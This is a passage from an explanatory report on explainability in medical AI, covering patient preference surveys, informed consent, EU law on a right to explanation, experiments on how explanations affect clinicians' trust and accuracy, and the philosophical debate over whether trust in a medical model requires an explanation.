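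The part-worths, unlike the weights, show how much each level of explanation adds. A system "not as explainable" as a physician scored −0.270, which is 0.566 above a system with no explanation and 1.376 below one that meets a physician's standard. People may therefore see little value in a partial explanation, such as a heat map. Responsibility mattered far more than explanation. An unexplained system with a doctor responsible has a total of 1.064, compared with −0.794 for a fully explained system that is itself responsible.

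Ploug and colleagues concede that their survey can't show what kind of explanation people want, because they defined explainability only by comparison with a physician. Physicians' explanations may not match how they reached their decisions. Respondents who asked for physician-like explanations from AI may have wanted a faithful account of the computation or just a sensible conversation about their illness.

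### Singapore and Germany

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Danish survey for Singapore, where 596 people completed it in 2023. Respondents again gave responsibility the most weight (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). They gave the quality of the AI's suggestions about 9%.

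Explanation counted for slightly more in Singapore than in Denmark, where its weight was 24.6% when measured as Toh and colleagues did, by the distance between the best and worst levels. The published Danish figure of 27.3%, which is almost identical to the Singapore weights, was calculated differently. The lower weight for responsibility in Singapore (31.5%, compared with 48.1% in Denmark) is harder to interpret. Toh and colleagues used a separate set of weights for each respondent, whereas the Danish weights come from average part-worths, in which opposite preferences cancel out. If half the respondents wanted AI only for minor illnesses and the other half felt just as strongly that it should treat everything, the average part-worths would be zero even though everyone cared about severity. This may be why severity got about 11% in Singapore and only 1.5% in Denmark. Since weights must add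 up to 100%, a larger share for severity leaves less for responsibility.

In Toh and colleagues' study, changing who was responsible affected respondents' choices more than changing the explanation did. Toh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that respondents had a stronger preference for explainability than for a doctor's responsibility, because "can be explained like a doctor's" had the highest part-worth of any level. That doesn't follow, because the two attributes had different numbers of levels. Responsibility had two levels, so their part-worths are equally far above and below zero. Explainability had three, so its best level could be further from zero even though its whole range was smaller.

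Neither survey found that sick people had very different priorities from other people. In Singapore, explainability had a weight of 25.9% among people with a chronic disease and 28.3% among those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Ploug and colleagues found no significant relationship between any of the weights and chronic illness, recent hospital stays or visits to a family doctor.

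*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) discusses a German conjoint survey of 178 patients and 115 dermatologists about AI for diagnosing skin cancer. Patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. About 42% of patients would not accept a system if neither they nor their dermatologist could follow its assessment. Dermatologists had the opposite priorities, giving about 33% to accuracy and 20% to explainability, although doctors are often assumed to care more about explanations than patients do.

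The 26.6% weight that the German patients gave explainability may be an imprecise measure of how much they wanted explanations. The worst level of explainability described a system that gave no reasons for individual cases and had also failed to show, in a clinical trial, that it focused on biologically relevant structures. People who avoided it may have been as worried about the failed check as about the missing reasons. Explainability also had five levels and accuracy only three, and attributes with more levels tend to get larger weights in conjoint surveys. But whether anyone could follow the assessment was a separate attribute, so the 26.6% doesn't include everything patients might call an explanation. Many of the patients had had melanoma, which could also have affected their answers.

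### Why jurors and survey respondents disagreed

The Danish and Singaporean surveys offered only systems that were at least as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues did this because they didn't expect hospitals to adopt anything worse, and they acknowledge that including a worse system would probably have made performance more important. But jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system that performed worse than an expert.

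An American survey gives an idea of how much this matters. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash, where an AI model makes an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Respondents compared six pairs of visits. The researchers measured how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit:

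| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
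| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |

Performance had the largest effect, but more than half of it came from avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. If the scale had started at a general practitioner's level, as the Danish scale started at a physician's, the remaining gain would have been 13.4 points, and performance would have ranked second to having a clinician present, even with no change in what people valued. Bracic and colleagues didn't test explanations, so their survey can't show how explanation compares with performance or a clinician's presence.

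The missing option can't account for the whole disagreement, though. Jurors could have chosen system B, which was partly explainable and as accurate as an expert, but few did in the medical cases. The Danish part-worths can be used to roughly predict how Danish respondents would have chosen between systems like B and C. A system that is as good as a physician but less explainable totals −0.589, and one that is significantly better but gives no explanation totals −0.569. Danish respondents would therefore have split almost evenly, while 31 of the 36 jurors chose C for stroke and 33 chose it for kidneys.

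Several other differences could explain the rest. Jurors thought about two specific, life-threatening situations, while the Danes imagined AI in hospitals generally. Jurors also had five days to question experts and consider what an error would mean. But people may put accuracy first even without such preparation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, who rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. According to Toh and colleagues, though, participants put accuracy first under high stakes when they had to trade one for the other. The jurors made a similar choice in the kidney scenario.

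The largest survey appears to contradict this. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found that they preferred explainable systems and decisions led by physicians. Toh and colleagues put the share who preferred explainable AI, even at the expense of accuracy, at about 70%. But this preference is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy people would give up. Someone might accept one extra mistake in a thousand cases to get an explanation, but not one in ten.

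Another survey result that Hekler and Buettner cite suggests that accuracy affects how comfortable people are with an unexplainable system. When the system was 90% accurate, 76.6% of respondents were uncomfortable with it, compared with 57.8% when its accuracy was above 98%. People who feel uneasy about a system may still accept it, however, especially if the alternative is more likely to be wrong.

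A doctor's involvement seems to matter in nearly every study that tested it. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) collected 2,675 responses to short medical stories, randomly varying details such as the disease and whether the AI was more accurate than a human. Bracic and colleagues report that people were much more likely to choose the AI if it had proved accurate or if their primary care clinician nudged them towards it. Patients may want explanations partly because they want someone to have checked the software for them.

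### Whether consent needs an explanation

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before they begin treatment. Some ethicists and lawyers argue that patients can't give it if the recommendation is unexplained, because they need to understand both their options and the reasons for the recommendation, and a black box hides those reasons.

The usual reply is that patients need to know a treatment's risks and benefits to consent to it, but not how it works. Blackman and Veerapen found this argument in several of the papers they reviewed. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully knowing how they work, and package leaflets list side effects rather than biochemical pathways. Blackman and Veerapen add that many diagnoses lack explanations too. Idiopathic illnesses have no known cause, and doctors reach some other diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. By one estimate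 they cite, up to two thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, yet hardly anyone argues that these patients can't consent to treatment.

The reply is convincing about how a drug works, but that differs from why a doctor recommends it to a particular patient. A psychiatrist who can't explain lithium's chemistry can still tell a patient that it often prevents manic episodes and that the patient has had two. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who similarly objects that doctors know which factors they weighed when they prescribed lithium, but not which factors a black box used.

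Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor who has other information about the patient can use it to form and explain her own recommendation, with the model as one input. A doctor with no other information, they argue, couldn't judge the model's explanation anyway and would have to rely on the model's track record. Most decision support fits the first case. Their argument about the second case overlooks that an explanation can reveal a mistake even to someone who couldn't have made the recommendation herself.

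Patients may notice mistakes in a model's output that others miss. Suppose a model ranks someone as a poor candidate for a transplant partly because he missed several appointments. He knows that the hospital sent the letters to his old address, but he can correct the mistake only if somebody tells him that the missed appointments counted against him. General information about the model's accuracy would not help. This is a stronger case for explaining individual outputs to patients than the claim that they need to understand how the software works.

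Consent also requires risk figures that apply to the patient. A model might pick the better of two drugs for 90% of patients overall, but for only 60% of those with kidney disease. A patient with kidney disease who hears only the first figure would seriously underestimate the chance of a bad recommendation. The doctor can correct this by reporting the model's test results for patients with kidney disease, which doesn't require explaining any particular output.

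The worry that models might impose their makers' values on patients has a similar answer. A cancer model designed to maximise survival could recommend aggressive treatment to someone who would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. One author in the review warns that patients lose their autonomy once a model's probabilities become prescriptions. Another replies that the problem is giving patients no choice, not the algorithm's opacity. The patient mainly needs to know what the model was designed to achieve and what the other options are.

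Others defend explanation as a way of respecting patients. A patient who understands how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis may find it easier to accept and may keep some dignity. The doctor can often give this explanation from the medical evidence. Jurors in the kidney case expected as much: they were content with an unexplained match but still wanted a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions.

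Bracic and colleagues note that hospitals rarely tell patients how well a model performs, who has approved it or what data its developers used. It is still an open question in the United States whether informed consent requires a doctor to disclose the use of AI at all.

### What European law gives patients

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, both when collecting personal data and when someone later asks for access to it. This requirement clearly covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, but it is much less clear that it covers a diagnosis a doctor makes with help from a model.

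For years, lawyers also disagreed about what counted as meaningful information. Ploug and colleagues describe two extremes, one where an organisation only has to say that a computer system contributed to the decision, and one where it has to provide enough detail for someone to reproduce every step. Blackman and Veerapen note that the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Critics took this to mean that no such right existed.

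The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so giving her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

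An explanation of what was "actually applied" has to be faithful, so a paragraph from a language model that is only plausible wouldn't meet this standard. The suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual. A hospital could produce one fairly easily for a risk score based on ten laboratory results, but it would be much harder for a retinal photograph, where nobody may be able to name the patterns that mattered.

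The ruling is about credit, and its effect on medicine depends mainly on whether a doctor really makes the decision. A clinician's signature may not always be enough to exempt a decision from the rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might make the same argument about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a model's score, but it is uncertain how the Court would rule in a medical case.

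Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it can cover decision support that the GDPR may not.

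But Article 86 doesn't cover most medical devices. Hekler and Buettner point out that the Act treats most healthcare AI as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Article 86 applies only to the listed uses, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and setting health insurance prices. A patient could therefore invoke it over an emergency triage score, but not over a chest X-ray model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

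Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so a patient who relied on it before December 2027 would probably have to argue about whether it applied yet.

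For medical devices, the Act's transparency rules mostly cover what the manufacturer tells the hospital. According to Hekler and Buettner, the required instructions for use include a system's accuracy, its known risks, its performance for specific groups of patients and any technical means of explaining its outputs. A patient who wants to know why an X-ray model flagged her lungs will still have to ask her doctor.

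## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

Doctors and patients often say that they would trust a model more if it explained its outputs. Experiments mostly support this, but a doctor who trusts a model more doesn't necessarily make better decisions with it. In several studies, explanations raised doctors' confidence but barely changed their accuracy. There is little evidence that explanations stop doctors from following wrong advice.

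### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a doctor's expectation that a model's outputs will be right, and researchers usually measure it by asking her for a rating. Reliance is acting on those outputs, whether or not she trusts them. She might distrust a sepsis alert but follow it because the hospital requires her to, or think highly of a tool she never opens. Trustworthiness is a property of the model. It depends on how well the model performs on the patients it is used on, which a hospital can test without asking doctors for their opinions.

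More trust is an improvement only where the model is reliable. Calibrated trust is high where the model tends to be right and low where it tends to be wrong. A doctor with calibrated trust might accept a model's reading of an ordinary chest X-ray but check it carefully when the patient has had part of a lung removed. Overreliance means following wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Borra and colleagues describe trust as a "calibrated, relational process" between clinicians and AI systems, rather than a fixed attribute of the software.

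### Which cases the doctor has to pick out

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the doctor alone would be right in 12 of the other 20. She gets 80 cases right if she always follows the model, and 92 if she uses her own judgement only when the model is wrong. If she would otherwise always follow the model, an explanation can help her get more cases right only if it helps her pick out some of those 12.

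Most doctors reject some of a model's advice, including some that is right. In general,

correct decisions = 80 − L + G

where L is the number of right outputs she rejects and G is the number of wrong outputs she corrects. Some invented numbers show how an explanation could change the result:

| | Right outputs rejected (L) | Wrong outputs corrected (G) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0 | 0 | 80 |
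| Uses her judgement, no explanation | 10 | 6 | 76 |
| Explanation makes her agree more often | 4 | 2 | 78 |
| Explanation reveals mistakes | 4 | 10 | 86 |
| Perfect selection | 0 | 12 | 92 |

An explanation that only makes her agree more often still raises her score from 76 to 78, although she now corrects two of the model's mistakes instead of six. In a study that reported only her accuracy, this would look like a success. But suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model is then right in only 60 of 100 cases. If she accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, and would still be right alone in 60% of the cases the model gets wrong, she will average 64.5 correct decisions without the explanation and 61 with it. To tell whether explanations help doctors distinguish good advice from bad or merely persuade them to agree, researchers have to include wrong advice and report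 the results for it separately.

### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately gave bad advice to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

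The clinicians assessed two patients unaided, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

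Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The model's predictions changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, clinicians were about 2.3 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than without them, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left them about four points less accurate than they were without any AI.

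These heat maps should have been unusually helpful, because they highlighted places where a doctor wouldn't look for pneumonia. But a clinician can't tell from a bright patch over the bones that the model has used bone density to estimate age, and age to predict pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who understood both would still have to disregard the model's number and make the diagnosis alone.

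Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations that were easier to read. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five scenarios came without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors, and made a third of the recommendations wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

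Some recommendations came with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to them. Others came with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Others came with a placebo explanation, which was just a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Without a recommendation, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

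| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Details of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the average score to 0.299. Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with details of the patient's history, the only explanation with which they scored significantly below their unaided level. But scores didn't differ significantly between explanations, so the experiment is better evidence that wrong advice does harm than that explaining it makes the harm worse.

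The clinicians also underused correct recommendations. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost exactly what they had scored without them. Their opinions of the recommendations were a poor guide to whether they followed them. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

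### When the advice is right

Explanations have helped more when the advice was correct. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same condition next to the patient's. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to resemble those of a very good system.

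When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula above shows where the advantage of boxes came from:

| Per 100 readings | Boxes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChestAId right | 75.3 | 75.2 |
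| Physician wrong despite right advice (L) | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| Physician right despite wrong advice (G) | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Physician right in total | 75.7 | 70.7 |

When ChestAId's advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes got half as many cases wrong as those who saw examples, but boxes didn't help physicians correct ChestAId's mistakes. Physicians who saw boxes did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion, and those who saw examples did worse than that. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

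Boxes probably worked partly because they gave physicians something to check. For a patient with a broken rib, physicians given correct advice found the fracture in 64% of readings when a box marked it, and in 46% when they saw another patient's fracture instead. But checking can't explain the whole effect, because boxes also led physicians to accept the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. The physicians were apparently unaware of the effect, since their ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

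Some studies give clinicians only correct advice, so a clinician who believes all of it gets a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explained advice made clinicians more accurate in a test of this kind.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% using AI without explanations and 83.8% using AI with them. The 95% interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 8.3 points.

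Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. The averages imply that specificity rose from about 68% to about 77%, so explanations spared roughly nine more of every 100 healthy patients a false alarm. The radiologists may have used the explanations to recognise the AI's false alarms, as one would hope, but they may also have been more willing to believe the AI when it correctly found nothing. These two possibilities would have very different consequences in a hospital where the AI is less accurate.

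### More trust, similar diagnoses

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) most clearly separates trust from accuracy. The study's AI looked for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It could list the features in words and outline them on the photograph. Tested without doctors, it had a balanced accuracy of 81%, about the same as an ordinary network.

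The study had three phases. Clinicians diagnosed moles alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

| | Alone | With AI | With explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations raised accuracy by less than one point, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with wrong diagnoses more often, though this too could be due to chance. Everyone saw the explained version last, so some of the extra confidence and trust may have come from practice.

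This trust was not well calibrated. In the final phase, clinicians could see whether the AI's diagnosis was certain, but their trust scores averaged 6.95 for certain diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Across both AI phases, trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Doctors who trust only advice they agree with will rarely let it correct them, although it is reasonable to trust a matching diagnosis somewhat more, because two independent opinions that agree are more likely to be right than one alone.

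When clinicians agreed with the AI, they also trusted it slightly more if its reasons resembled the ones they had given earlier. The correlation was only 0.087, too weak to matter much by itself, but such a resemblance might be one way an explanation increases trust without adding information.

In a later experiment, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 moles. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. If accuracy improved equally on melanomas and harmless moles, that is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy on brain MRIs rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and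 to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the further rise wasn't statistically significant.

Studies of doctors' self-reported trust tend to be more positive. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found a significant link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies, and little or none in two. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) reports that physicians felt comfortable with a psychiatric tool partly because they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. Such a tool may be excellent, but it probably doesn't change many of their decisions.

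### Written reasons from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's written reasons help doctors. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

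Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than that of those who saw only a diagnosis, though the interval for the second figure runs from 0.3 to 14.2. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

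| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (top choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because the researchers counted correct and incorrect explanations separately. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were much better at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw five possible diagnoses, but no better than those who saw only one diagnosis. GPT-4 was wrong in just four of the step-by-step cases, so the 30% comes from 92 decisions and isn't very precise.

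Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, by one case in 20. Spitzer and colleagues therefore separately analysed the cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong. Radiologists were correct in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with only a diagnosis, which wasn't a significant difference. But this comparison leaves out cases where the advice might have mattered most, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The experiment is decent evidence for asking a language model to reason before it answers, but weaker evidence that its reasons help doctors catch mistakes.

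The poor result for five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors routinely compare several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses. A radiologist who rejects a wrong answer also still has to find the right one. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. By the earlier formula, the radiologists with its help lost more by rejecting its right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones.

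### Why the results differ

An explanation can help a doctor find mistakes only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the explanation looks odd for half of the 20 wrong outputs and a tenth of the 80 right ones. Of the 18 outputs with odd explanations, 10 will be wrong. That is 56%, compared with 20% of all outputs, so the doctor knows which ones to check more carefully. If explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong outputs, they don't help her decide which to reject. Even when an explanation is faithful, she may not notice a difference. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment pointed to the wrong features, and clinicians still followed the advice.

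Explanations that expose mistakes may also be unpopular. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes interviews with radiologists who used three kinds of explanation for an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the kind that resembled clinical reasoning. A kind that let them check individual lesions lowered their confidence in the AI when it exposed an error, and an abstract display did so when it revealed faults in the AI's overall decisions. A developer who chose the explanations that users trusted most might discard the ones that best revealed mistakes.

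Clinicians need expertise to recognise the model's mistakes. An outline around black dots on a skin image is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the dots are suspicious. If a junior doctor would be right in only three of the 20 cases that the model gets wrong, overriding it in exactly those three would raise her score only from 80 to 83. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying device, tended to gain slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

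In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists rated correct advice as much more useful than wrong advice, while other physicians saw only a small difference. The effect of boxes also differed between the two groups, which averaging them would have hidden. Boxes helped radiologists only when ChestAId's confidence was low, but helped the other physicians only when it gave correct advice with high confidence, perhaps because the box and the high percentage together persuaded them.

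An explanation that helps a clinician who has time to study it may not help the same clinician during a night shift. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on ChestAId's advice with boxes and 23 seconds with typical examples. A busy radiologist might welcome the shorter time, but physicians may have used the extra four seconds to check the advice. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, a sign of greater mental effort. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) argues that some clinicians need substantial time to understand a model, and reports that participants rushed through its questionnaire.

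Studies disagree because they measure different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. They include a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, and the experiment in which heat maps added almost nothing to neurosurgeons' accuracy. These results can both be true because the survey measured clinicians' opinions and the experiment measured their performance. Even the experiment that the review rates most rigorous measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 people who weren't medical experts.

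### What simulated cases leave out

The main experiments used written cases or stored images, which let researchers show the same patient to hundreds of clinicians and control when the model was wrong. But a doctor at the bedside can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. These are the obvious ways to catch a model's mistake, so clinicians might follow wrong advice less often in practice than in the experiments. Or they might follow it more often, because participants in an experiment can concentrate on one case without other patients waiting.

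Wrong advice was also unusually common in some experiments. Half of the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed came from biased models, and a third of Jacobs and colleagues' recommendations were wrong. If a hospital's model is wrong once in 50 cases, doctors may stop checking it long before it makes a mistake. But they may also learn from experience which patients it handles badly. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this learning by telling participants that every recommendation came from a different model.

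A one-hour experiment can't show how trust develops over months. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) cites research in which people's trust in an automated system fell quickly after it made errors and was hard to restore, even after the system became reliable. It also cites evidence that good explanations can partly offset the loss of trust that unreliability causes. But if a hospital's model has started to fail because the patients have changed, doctors' loss of trust is a useful warning, and a persuasive explanation might delay it.

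Better diagnoses don't always lead to better health. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who says accuracy is far from enough for good outcomes, partly because people respond to an algorithm's output differently from their own judgement or a colleague's advice. A correct diagnosis of heart failure may change nothing if the patient was already receiving the right treatment, while one missed melanoma can be fatal. To measure whether explanations improve patients' health, a hospital would have to randomly assign clinicians to explained or unexplained versions of the same model and then follow their patients.

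## Whether trust in a medical model requires an explanation

Experiments can show whether explanations help doctors make better decisions. They can't settle whether a doctor may rely on a model that gives no explanation, because that depends on what counts as a good reason to believe an output. The argument against relying on such models has three premises:

1. Clinicians should rely on an output only if they have good reason to believe it.
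2. They have good reason to believe an output only if they know why the model produced it.
3. A black box doesn't let them know why it produced an output.

If all three are true, clinicians shouldn't rely on black boxes.

The third premise is true by definition, because a black box is a model whose reasons its users can't understand. The first is hard to reject as long as "believe" covers probabilities. A doctor who orders a scan because a model puts the risk of a blood clot at 5% needs good reason to believe that estimate, even though she doesn't believe the patient has a clot. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, called the explanation premise here because it makes explanation necessary.

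Blackman and Veerapen sorted the 34 papers they reviewed, which appeared in 25 journals over six years, by whether they supported or opposed a need for explainability. They found no consensus and no trend over time. Many of the papers follow either Alex John London or Luciano Floridi. London, the philosopher who defended the asthma rule, puts accuracy above explanation. Floridi wants explainability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

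### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London argues that medicine has never followed the explanation premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) lists other examples from the debate, including penicillin in its early decades and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. Doctors had good reason to believe these treatments worked because they had seen the results.

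A convincing explanation of why a treatment should work can even be worse than no explanation. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London describes how surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they thought that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Another author in the review gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to heart attack patients to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but the drugs caused more of those deaths. A doctor who knew only why the drugs were supposed to work had a worse basis for prescribing them than one who had read the trial results.

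These examples refute the claim that doctors must understand the mechanism of everything they use, but they don't show that a good trial result is as informative about a model as about a drug. Grote argues that it is less informative about a model. A lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, whereas a model's input depends on cameras, lighting and record-keeping as well as on the patient. A model that did well in a trial may therefore do badly at another hospital in the same city, as the eye-disease model did in a poorly lit Thai clinic. Grote concedes that philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials apply in ordinary practice, so the difference is one of degree.

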